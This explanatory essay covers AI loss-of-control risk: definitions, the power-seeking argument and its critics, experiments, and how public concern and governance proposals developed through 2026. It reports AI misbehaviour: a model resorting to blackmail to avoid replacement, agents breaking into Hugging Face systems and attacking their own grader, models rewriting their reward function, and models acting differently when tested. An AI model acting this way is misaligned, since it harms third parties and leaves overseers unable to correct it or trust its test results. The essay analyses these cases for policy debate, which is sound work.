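# From public concern about AI existential risk to governance proposals

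## What losing control of AI means, and why experts disagree about it

Losing control of artificial intelligence (AI) means that AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. Researchers worried about this long before anyone could build such systems. In 2023, open letters put the worry on front pages, and company heads, legislators and much of the public have since come to share it. Some of them want laws to prevent it. Specialists still disagree about whether it could happen and how much warning there would be. Much of the disagreement is about the steps of a single argument, but some of it arises only because people use the same words for different things.

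### What the words mean

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord includes a collapse of civilization with no recovery and a dystopia with no way out, even if people survive. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) found that in public debate, supporters and critics alike use "existential", "catastrophic" and "extreme" as synonyms. It proposes keeping "existential" for extinction, because that is what most speakers mean. The wider definition has an advantage for someone drafting a rule, because humanity could permanently lose control of AI without dying out. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) argues that a loss of control with no recovery could leave people alive but completely marginalized.

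Loss of control has no agreed definition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reserves the term for cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), sets a lower bar, requiring only that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) compares many definitions and finds them too diverse to yield a common one. It instead sorts cases by severity and by how hard they are to end. A "deviation" is minor and easy to interrupt, "bounded" loss of control does grave harm but can still be ended, and "strict" loss of control is both grave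 and lasting.

People could lose control of AI in several ways. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) distinguish active from passive loss of control in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. In the active kind, AI systems get around or oppose human oversight. In the passive kind, people hand important decisions to AI because their competitors do or because they trust the results, until the decisions become too complex or opaque for anyone to check. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that people could deliberately release a highly autonomous system. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), people could also lose control without any AI gaining it, if AI disrupted their affairs badly enough. The best-known argument about loss of control, and most objections to that argument, concern the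 active kind.

Many proposals target frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and frontier developers, the companies that make them. This year's frontier model may not count as one next year. Superintelligence is AI that exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks. It might be reached through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research needed to build more capable ones, which then do the same. The mathematician Irving John Good described this idea in 1965 and thought it could lead to an "intelligence explosion".

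American official documents now use "superintelligence" in another sense. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that President Donald Trump had signed an executive order on September 29, 2026, to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (SI). The law firm Wiley Rein (2026) explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* that the order covers agencies' communications and other non-statutory documents. It borrows its definition of SI from an existing statute, which describes a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward objectives that humans set. Even a spam filter fits that definition, so a federal department that promotes Super Intelligence does not mean what Senator Bernie Sanders means when he calls for a ban on superintelligence. Existing laws, regulations and contracts keep their wording for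 now, though the president's science adviser must propose a statutory definition of SI. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both terms on one State Department page, and California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence".

### The argument for concern

The argument starts from the goals of AI systems. Developers increasingly build these systems as agents, programs that choose their own intermediate steps toward an outcome. An agent has a goal in the sense that its actions keep steering toward some result as circumstances change, whether or not it has feelings.

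A system can end up with a different goal from the one its developers intended. Training rewards what developers can measure, which may not match what they care about. Thorstad (2026), a critic of the argument, gives a fair sample of the evidence for this step in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Researchers rewarded one agent for keeping down the number of visibly dry tomato plants, and it learned to put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. In other cases the reward is sound but the system learns the wrong lesson from it, which researchers call goal misgeneralization. An agent that had learned to open chests with keys began collecting keys and ignoring the chests once keys were plentiful.

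The philosopher Nick Bostrom observed that the same intermediate steps are useful for very different goals, and called this instrumental convergence. Whatever its goal, a system is more likely to reach it if it keeps running, holds on to that goal and gathers resources. A system could therefore seek power and self-preservation even if nobody built it to.

The last step is that stronger systems are harder to correct. If people notice that a system has the wrong goal and try to shut it down or retrain it, they become an obstacle to that goal. A weak system can do little to stop them, but one that plans and persuades better than people do might hide the fault until they could no longer correct it. Recursive self-improvement could shorten the time between weak and strong systems.

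The philosopher Joe Carlsmith split this reasoning into six claims about the period to 2070: (1) building powerful AI agents will become possible and affordable; (2) there will be strong incentives to build them; (3) aligned agents, which pursue what people intend, will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy; (4) some misaligned agents will seek power over humans in high-impact ways; (5) this problem will grow until humanity as a whole is disempowered; and (6) that disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe. The conclusion depends on all six claims, so a critic needs to refute only one.

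### Whether power-seeking follows from having goals

Thorstad disputes the claim about power, mainly by separating three statements that are usually made together. The first is that power would help with a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of intelligent agents would in fact pursue power. The third is that they would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Only the third supports the argument, and it is far stronger than the other two. Thorstad writes that money would serve many of his own goals, yet he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

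Misalignment can also fall far short of catastrophe. A system that gave slightly too much weight to people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. Catastrophe requires a system that gives far too little weight to the disempowerment of humanity, or so much weight to something else that it outweighs nearly any harm to humanity. Thorstad doubts that the tomato and key examples are evidence of such extreme misalignment, since they involve very simple systems, and he expects broad training to reduce such errors. Language models also interpret moral instructions rather well. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to imagine itself as a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would infect every living person with tumors to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

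That exchange is the weakest part of his case. It shows how a model answered a question about a monstrous plan, but the concern is what systems do when a task pushes them toward one. Uuk and colleagues review experiments closer to that question. Lynch and colleagues (2025) put 16 major models into staged crises and observed behavior that resisted shutdown. Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models on tasks that were progressively easier to game, and the models went on to rewrite their own reward function well under one percent of the time. Training for harmlessness did not remove the behavior. Both setups are artificial, but they show that a model's skill at discussing morality does not guarantee that it will act morally.

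There is also a mathematical version of the argument, by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021), and here Thorstad is on firmer ground. They model an agent that moves among a finite set of states, collects a reward R(s) in each state s, and discounts later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1. The power of a state is roughly how well an agent starting there can expect to do, averaged over the reward functions it might have:

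Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the value of the best available policy, and E is the average over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for being in the starting state, and the fraction keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. Turner and colleagues prove that if the futures reachable from one state include a relabeled copy of those reachable from another, the first state has at least as much power under most ways of shuffling rewards among states. Because an agent that has been shut down stays in one state forever, most shufflings favor staying on. They also conjecture that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense.

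Thorstad has three replies. First, the theorem is about keeping options open, and "power" here means only being well placed to achieve one's goals, which might be to save the whales. Second, the result is easy to manipulate. If the single "off" state is replaced with a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favor going there and staying. Either the danger has an easy fix, or counting reward functions is a poor guide to behavior. The third reply is the strongest. What most shuffled values would favor is little evidence of which values training actually produces. When someone helps an old lady across the street and would hate to rob her, it is not just luck that those two values aren't reversed.

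If Thorstad is right, the question shifts from mathematics to how reliably training produces the values developers intend, which is an empirical matter. He does not show that training does this reliably. He concludes that the leading arguments fail to establish the strong claim, and adds that so much policy interest ought to rest on a correspondingly strong argument. Uuk and colleagues place the burden of proof differently. They favor steady investment in testing over dismissal or alarm, because loss of control might be irreversible and the evidence can improve. People could agree on all the facts and still disagree about where the burden of proof belongs.

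### What experiments have found

Uuk and colleagues assessed 19 studies on eight properties that would make loss of control possible, including strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication (a system copying itself without help). Three of the researchers scored each study on whether it measured the property it claimed to measure, covered the property's full scope, and produced results that would carry over to real use. Their overall verdict was "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the evidence, not a probability. It means that there are signs of danger, but the studies reporting them have serious limitations.

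Six of the eight properties received that grade. Autonomous replication was rated "speculative" because one study found evidence for it and another found evidence against it. Situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and whether it is being tested, was rated "weakly implausible". No study did well on whether its results would carry over to real use. Perhaps no study of the most dangerous abilities could do so responsibly, since a fully realistic test would itself be dangerous.

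Three of the six authors work at the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the 2023 letter that called for a pause, so they are unlikely to be biased toward dismissing the risk. They also chose studies partly for their influence, which favors striking results, and still could not reach a stronger conclusion. However, their evidence stops with models from mid-2025, and some of it is out of date. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes models as increasingly likely to recognize a test and behave differently in it. That is hard to reconcile with the low grade for situational awareness, and it makes reassuring test results harder to trust. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* similarly treats newer studies as early evidence about component abilities, not as proof that current systems can cause full loss of control.

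Actual incidents have not settled the disagreement, because people interpret them differently. Archer and Suhendra (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, discuss an Anthropic model that resorted to blackmail to avoid replacement, and OpenAI models that breached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They argue that a truly general intelligence would step back from a ruinous command and question it, while a language model only extends the story it is already in. In their view, these incidents therefore show the limits of the models' generality, and the idea of an all-powerful system carrying out an absurd order is self-contradictory. They may be right about what intelligence is, but a program that can break into a company's network and cannot question its own plan is dangerous whether or not it counts as generally intelligent, and the essay acknowledges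 that such systems pose risks.

### Whether there would be time to react

Another common objection is that even if a system went wrong, people would step in before it got far. Taking over anything large requires computers, electricity, money and human cooperation, and acquiring each takes time and tends to leave traces. Swoboda and colleagues call this the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument and count it among the three most popular arguments against the existential-risk view. Experiments on replication lend it some support. Models up to mid-2025 could do parts of what replication requires, but neither study that Uuk and colleagues reviewed showed a system sustaining itself through a realistic series of obstacles such as acquiring resources and evading detection.

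Checkpoints help only if somebody watches them and is willing to act. A deceptive system would be harder to observe, and Uuk and colleagues warn that in the worst cases people might be unable to detect an incident or recover from it. In passive loss of control, there may be no alarming moment, since people would have approved every step. The time available to act also depends on how fast capabilities grow. Giella reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, recently wrote that he finds it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of recursive self-improvement without constraints.

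The most developed case for expecting AI's effects to arrive more slowly comes from researchers who expect rapid progress in AI itself. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compared AI to electricity and the internet, technologies that transformed societies, rather than to a separate species. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announced a new research organization in November 2026. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the pace of its effects depends mainly on how fast people and organizations change. For instance, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. They want to ask how testing could become faster, whereas enthusiasts ignore the delay and defenders of the status quo accept it as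 fixed.

They group many AI chief executives with some of the industry's fiercest critics, since both expect superintelligence to overwhelm institutions. They grant that slowing development can provide valuable time, but they want a broad set of defenses, with most attention to resilience, society's ability to absorb harm, which they call the most neglected. They also take recursive self-improvement seriously, and doubt that the usual tests capture it, because those tests favor tasks with easily verified answers. When they had frontier agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

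This position is stronger against forecasts of overnight social transformation than against the fear of losing control of a system inside its developer's own network. Hospitals, courts and employers slow the spread of AI through society, but they have little influence over what happens inside a frontier developer, where one company builds the model, tests it and gives it access to its own computers. That is also where recursive self-improvement would take place. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their research tests regularly, and a change in the results would matter a good deal to both sides.

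### Misuse, present harms and the work of making a rule

Loss of control differs from misuse, in which an AI system causes harm because a person directs it to. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of researchers who showed that a system for designing medicines could just as easily generate thousands of candidate chemical weapons. Loss of control also differs from harms that AI causes today, such as discrimination against job applicants or loss of privacy, where the people in charge could switch the system off but have not. These categories can overlap. A person might deliberately release a system that nobody can then recall, and an AI's skill at persuasion or self-replication matters for both misuse and loss of control. Still, the remedies differ. Limits on who may use a model restrain criminals but do nothing about a model acting inside the company that built it. Regulators can look for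 discrimination in records of past decisions, but after a severe loss of control they might have no chance to apply what they learned.

Turning public concern about AI into a rule takes several steps. Someone has to trace where the concern comes from, then find out how many people share it and how much it matters to them when nobody prompts them. Whoever drafts the rule has to define the danger and the systems covered, often with a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which the rule applies. Someone then has to choose a measure, which might be outside inspection, a pause (temporarily halting some class of development) or pacing (slowing the growth of capabilities without halting it). The measure needs a way to check compliance and enough political support for a legislature, a government or a group of countries to adopt it. Afterward, someone has to judge whether it reduced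 the danger.

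## How the concern spread among researchers, technologists and policymakers

Long before anyone could build intelligent machines, mathematicians warned that people might lose control of them. For about sixty years, few people outside universities paid attention. The concern then spread through books, open letters, grants, fellowships and newspapers. In 2026, a security incident and a resignation at two leading AI companies spread it much further.

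Anyone judging such a warning should ask who is giving it, what evidence they have, and what they stand to gain or lose if people believe them. The answers help to weigh a warning but cannot settle whether it is true, because neither owning shares in an AI company nor giving up a well-paid job to speak out determines whether someone is right. Claims about a warning's influence need the same care. Officials often act soon after a famous letter, but they might have acted anyway. A documented link, such as a donor recommending a particular book or a legislature voting on a particular text, is better evidence than timing.

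### The first warnings

In a 1951 lecture, the British mathematician Alan Turing predicted that thinking machines would soon outstrip people and at some stage take control. He credited the idea to the novelist Samuel Butler, who had written about it in 1872. Turing offered no evidence beyond his general argument that machines could think, and he proposed no remedy.

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), made most of the modern argument about AI risk in 1960, and he had no AI company to promote. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, his article in the journal *Science*, described existing checkers programs that learned from past games and could beat their own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. Wiener argued that people might be able to understand a machine's behavior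 in principle but still understand it too late to correct it, although most people assumed that a machine's maker could always do so. For example, the owner of a bottle factory run by a program for maximum production could go bankrupt before learning that he should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener concluded that anyone who starts a machine too fast to interrupt should be sure that its purpose is the one they really want.

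Irving John Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, drew a very different practical lesson. He opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) by stating that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He defined it as a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, a definition reprinted in History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*. He expected these machines to design all later ones and declined to guess what principles they would use. People now cite the paper for the danger of an intelligence explosion, although Good wanted to start one soon.

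*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) traces Good's idea through the writers Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil, who popularized it, to Nick Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the concern to a much wider readership. He argued that people might be unable to restrain a machine far more intelligent than themselves, so they would have to work out how to control it before building it. His argument was philosophical because no such system yet existed to test it on. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, recommended the book on Twitter in August 2014 and added that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Because Musk named the book, this is one of the few early cases of documented influence.

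### The letters of 2015 and 2017

In January 2015 the non-profit Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico, attended by Musk and dozens of researchers. Within days the institute released an open letter. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) recommended more research on making AI systems do what people want. It mentioned "potential pitfalls" but not extinction, so a signature revealed little about what the signatory feared. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, counted over 70 scientists and safety researchers as signatories at the launch, and the total has since passed 11,000. The signatories included the physicist Stephen Hawking, the neural-network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and all three founders of the AI company DeepMind. Yann LeCun,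 who ran Facebook's AI laboratory and later became a prominent skeptic of existential risk, also signed.

The letter contained no requests to governments, and the quickest response to it was funding. On January 15, Musk announced $10 million for research grants aimed at carrying out the letter's recommendations, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. The Future of Life Institute was to administer the grants.

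A second conference, at Asilomar in California in January 2017, produced a bolder text, the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017). Most of its 23 principles are about research, ethics and shared benefits, but the last few directly concern existential risk. They call for planning for and mitigating catastrophic or existential risks in proportion to their expected impact, and for strict safety and control measures on systems that could recursively improve or copy themselves. Another principle is that teams building AI should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. The signatories included Musk, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis, and research leaders at OpenAI, Google, Facebook and Apple.

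California's legislature endorsed the principles in August 2018. The Future of Life Institute (2018) reported a unanimous vote in the state senate. An analysis by the California State Assembly counted more than 60 Assembly members as co-authors and described a later resolution as virtually identical. The researchers clearly influenced lawmakers in this case, because lawmakers voted on the researchers' own text. But a resolution of this kind only expresses an opinion and requires nothing of companies, which makes unanimity easier to reach.

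In August 2017, founders and heads of AI and robotics companies wrote to the United Nations about autonomous weapons, which are more a matter of misuse than of loss of control. Fortune (2017) counted 116 signatories, including Musk and DeepMind's Mustafa Suleyman, and noted that the letter was more cautious than its press release, which said the group wanted a ban. In the Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017), the signatories welcomed an earlier decision to set up a group of government experts, so reading that decision as a response to the letter would overrate the letter's effect.

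### Money, fellowships and newspapers

Musk's gift was an early example of private money building a field. The foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, became the largest source of such money. Funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, it paid for technical research, university centers and advocacy when governments funded little such work. Many of the people involved belong to effective altruism, a movement that looks for ways to do the most good with a given amount of money or time.

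Some of the money also reached government offices. *Politico* reported in October 2023 that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy had funded, was paying the salaries of fellows who worked on AI in Senate offices and federal agencies. Critics saw this as a donor buying influence over which AI risks Congress noticed. Scientific societies have long made similar arrangements, placing experts in congressional offices that cannot afford their own. A fellowship certainly gives fellows access, but a list of placements is not enough to show that they influenced a rule. That would require comparing drafts to find what the fellows changed.

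Oldenburg and Papyshev argue more broadly that predictions of AI doom shape the movement's funding and policy priorities, and that this way of thinking favors expert-led, centralized control and leaves less room for democratic debate. Their evidence on policy is thin because they compare one manifesto-style text from each of three camps: people worried about existential risk, accelerationists who want to build AI faster, and critics focused on present harms. This comparison can show what each camp takes for granted, but not whether any legislator acted on it. They themselves say only that the narratives have the potential to enter policymaking.

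Two of the donors, Moskovitz and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, also invested in the AI company Anthropic, with Tallinn leading an early investment. Tallinn also helped found both the Future of Life Institute and the Cambridge center. These ties do not discredit the research the donors paid for, but they do mean that signatures and reports from several organizations may be less independent than they look, because the same few people may have founded or funded them all.

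Newspapers carried the concern to people who had never heard of any of these groups. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) studied coverage of AI in the *New York Times* from January 1986 to mid-2016. They searched more than three million articles and found over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. Three paid online workers read each paragraph, rated how optimistic it was about AI, and marked which hopes and concerns from a list it mentioned. Coverage of AI fell to its lowest point in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by roughly two or three to one throughout, but the share of AI articles mentioning loss of control more than tripled from its level in the 1980s.

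That last result rests on only 231 mentions, so few that Fast and Horvitz counted a paragraph if just one of the three workers marked it. When they tested this rule on another concern, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the paragraphs it caught did not belong. Requiring two workers to agree would have removed those errors but missed 41 percent of the genuine cases. Their definition of loss of control also included scenarios like those of the *Terminator* films, so some of the growth may reflect which films were in theaters. They also trained a program on the newspaper paragraphs and ran it on Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015, where it found a similar rise. The evidence therefore supports a rise but not an exact figure for its size.

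Fast and Horvitz call the cause of the 2009 upturn unclear. The upturn followed both new successes with neural networks and a front-page story about a meeting where computer scientists debated whether to limit research that could lead to loss of human control. Eric Horvitz had co-chaired the panel behind that meeting and later signed the 2015 letter, so he was measuring a public discussion he had helped start. The case does clearly show one route, in which a reporter covered a meeting of researchers and readers learned that some experts were worried.

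Press coverage and expert opinion also influence each other. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, analyzed millions of newspaper articles and Twitter posts from 2018 to 2024 and interviewed 57 AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. They found that the debate over whether to slow AI down or speed it up had become one of the main ways people made sense of the technology. They aimed to build a theory rather than test causes, so their study cannot show whether journalists took the question from researchers or the reverse. Newspaper coverage is also a poor substitute for opinion polls as a measure of what people think.

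### 2023: a pause, a departure and one sentence

In March 2023, days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that made slowing AI a subject of public debate. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to publicly and verifiably stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not. Their reason, quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), was an "out-of-control race" to build systems that not even their makers can understand, predict or reliably control. Many people took the letter as a demand to halt AI altogether. Two days after the first headlines, the organizers explained in the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) that they did not want to stop other research or withdraw products already on the market.

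More than 1,100 people, including Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, had signed the letter when it made the news, according to Fortune (2023). The total later passed 31,000. Some signatories had a commercial interest in a pause. A freeze at the level of GPT-4 would have given Emad Mostaque's Stability AI and Connor Leahy's Conjecture time to catch up with OpenAI, and Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, within months. But academics such as Bengio, who had no competing product, also signed.

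No leading company paused and no government ordered a moratorium. The European Union continued to advance its AI law, but it had been working on that since 2021, so this is not evidence that the letter worked. Tegmark, who organized the letter, told The Guardian (2023) six months later that executives had kept going because they were in a "race to the bottom". He had not expected the letter to stop them. Later campaigners have repeated, amended or attacked the letter's specific demand ever since.

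Hinton left Google in May. He told the *New York Times* that he wanted to speak about the dangers of AI without having to consider the effect on his employer, and that Google had acted responsibly. His concern was not new, since he had signed the 2015 letter while working there, but he no longer thought that machines more intelligent than people were 30 to 50 years away. He presented no experiment, and people took his warning seriously because he had helped to invent the methods behind the new systems. That work qualifies him better to judge how quickly they were improving than how governments or economies would respond.

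At the end of May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Hinton and Bengio. Critics could no longer dismiss extinction as the worry of a few outsiders. But the statement didn't commit anyone to anything, which helps explain why competitors could agree on it.

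Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, responded to the statement by saying that his government was looking at the matter very carefully, and in November he hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The statement may have strengthened officials' interest in the risk, but they were interested before it appeared. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) wrote that same day, in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, that Downing Street had already invoked the risk and that a White House strategy document had mentioned it.

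Lazar and colleagues also asked why, if the signatories thought that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the companies among them were not shutting down their data centers. They supposed that most signatories believed the danger was still some way off, and concluded that harms already under way should come first. That reading was reasonable in 2023 but has become harder to sustain, because some of the people still building frontier models now say that the danger could arrive within a few years.

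### The call for a prohibition

By 2025 some campaigners were asking for more than a six-month delay. In October the Future of Life Institute released the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that people could develop it safely and controllably. Hinton, Bengio and Wozniak signed, and so did people who rarely agree about politics, including Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser. The institute has since counted more than 134,000 signatures.

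The statement did not lead to a ban. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. Their demand resembles the statement's, but the bill came eleven months and several larger shocks later, so the resemblance alone does not show that the statement inspired it.

The breadth of the coalition shows how far the concern had spread better than the number of signatures does. Anyone can sign an online statement, and even a very large count leaves out the people who declined. Support from political opponents at least makes it less likely that the concern is confined to one party or one industry.

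### July to September 2026

The next large statement came from employees of frontier AI developers, 1,171 of whom signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) in July 2026. They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to pace automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

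The signatories had access to unreleased systems that outside experts lacked. The chief scientists of OpenAI and of Meta's AI division signed, as did Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and senior staff at Google. With so many superiors on the list, an ordinary employee risked little by joining. The signatures did not commit the companies to anything, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, opposed a coordinated slowdown two months later. Leo Gao of OpenAI said in a personal comment that the employees were appealing to a government because nobody was willing to stop alone. In September, Amodei still listed coordination with government support as a goal to be achieved.

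That summer, both sides also had new incidents to examine. Within about a week of each other, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models they were testing had escaped their test setups and entered real computer systems without permission. In the more serious case, a group of OpenAI agents broke into computers at Hugging Face. Nobody had told the agents to attack those targets, which were unrelated to their task, and they also tried to break into the system grading their work. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal. Both companies paused some of their tests while they added monitoring and safeguards.

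This incident shows that agents can attack real systems without instructions to do so, which people had previously only predicted. It does not show that stronger agents would cause a catastrophe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes a personal worry that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The incident can fairly be treated as established, but the forecast is a well-informed person's opinion, and nobody can check its timetable in advance.

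On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned in a series of posts on X. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Gambling with our lives* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by Fortune.

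Coxon's argument was narrower than the headlines suggested. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they are under, not fake. He wrote that researchers can see the hazards but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. He also thought that private companies should not be making this decision alone. Coxon had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, so he knew the pace of development at first hand. His posts drew on that experience and on publicly visible progress, not on a hidden test result. He gave up his career in the industry, which is good evidence that he was sincere.

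A reply from Evan Hubinger, a colleague who stayed and who leads alignment science at Anthropic, may have been more informative. Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 percent. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. His percentage is a personal judgment that no established method could confirm, but knowing the state of Anthropic's alignment work is part of his job.

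Sanders answered within a day. He repeated that the people building the technology admit it could threaten humanity's future, and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. The insiders' influence on him is documented but limited. They gave him a better argument for a pause and a ban, but Axios had already reported on his push for both on September 3, before Coxon resigned. The resignation may have mattered more to other members of Congress, some of whom were soon begging the Speaker to keep the House in session to act on AI.

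Amodei published his essay on September 12. He argued that companies must slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, and proposed outside evaluators inside each company, coordination among democracies, and finally an agreement with authoritarian governments. His two reasons were the Hugging Face incident and the speed at which AI was beginning to improve AI; he did not include Coxon's resignation four days earlier. He explicitly linked the essay to the July statement, which he had signed, by borrowing its phrase and pointing readers to it. He still thinks that a pause made little sense in 2023, when the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. He compares studying those models for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

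Three rivals endorsed the essay within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Musk wrote "Dario is right" after an hour. Berkowitz writes that he had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, but Musk signed the pause letter in 2023. Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, agreed that companies need to pace frontier AI development. Hassabis said the direction was correct but the details still needed work.

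The speed of these endorsements makes the essay look more persuasive than it probably was. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that OpenAI had published a long policy text days earlier. It supported mandatory national safety requirements and international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop, so Altman was agreeing with a position his company already held. He has also stressed that progress will still be rapid, only slower than it could be. The endorsements mattered because the heads of competing companies had now said in public that they would accept a slower pace, and others could hold them to it.

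### Marketing, capture and the replies

Ever since AI industry leaders joined in warning about existential risk, people have accused the industry of raising the alarm for its own benefit. One accusation is that the warnings are marketing, because a product that might end the world sounds immensely powerful. Another is that the companies want regulatory capture, meaning rules that suit the businesses they are supposed to restrain.

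Marketing could explain why companies repeat the concern, but not where it came from, since Wiener and Bostrom had nothing to sell. Coxon denied that his posts were a "marketing stunt", and he had little reason to advertise an industry he was leaving. Hubinger's admission that his employer has no plan would also be an unlikely way to promote the company, particularly when Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. But investors may still take warnings of enormous danger as evidence that the technology is enormously powerful, so the companies' public warnings and disclosure of incidents don't rule out a marketing motive.

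On September 12, David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". But a refusal would not prove this, because a company that sincerely feared a disaster would also refuse to slow down alone if it believed a less careful rival would take its place. Sacks and others also argue that slowing down would let China catch up, which, if true, gives even a sincere company a reason to wait for the government. Sacks has an interest of his own, since investors in AI generally gain from fewer restrictions.

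Smaller actions are better evidence. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators without waiting for others, and OpenAI followed. Altman also said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. These steps required some sacrifice, although none commits a company to a particular slower rate.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) makes the most careful version of the charge. He believes that Amodei means what he writes, but objects that every one of the proposals benefits Anthropic, which was ahead in the race and had just had two consecutive profitable quarters. Amodei wants the government to require everyone to do the testing that Anthropic already does, so the new costs would fall mainly on competitors. Amodei was also not worried enough to delay his own company's sale of shares. Karpf expects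 Anthropic to revise its proposals whenever they get in its way, and he would rather see regulators enforce the law and hold companies liable for the harm they cause.

This criticism is hard to answer, but it concerns who should write the rule and does not make the danger any smaller. Careful and cynical companies alike will favor requirements they already meet. Someone drafting a law can check who already complies with each clause, who would have to pay, and whether the company that suggested it could later escape it. The July statement is less open to Karpf's objection than the essay, because its signatories worked for competing companies that could not all gain an advantage over one another from the same rule, though they could all gain from a rule that kept newcomers out.

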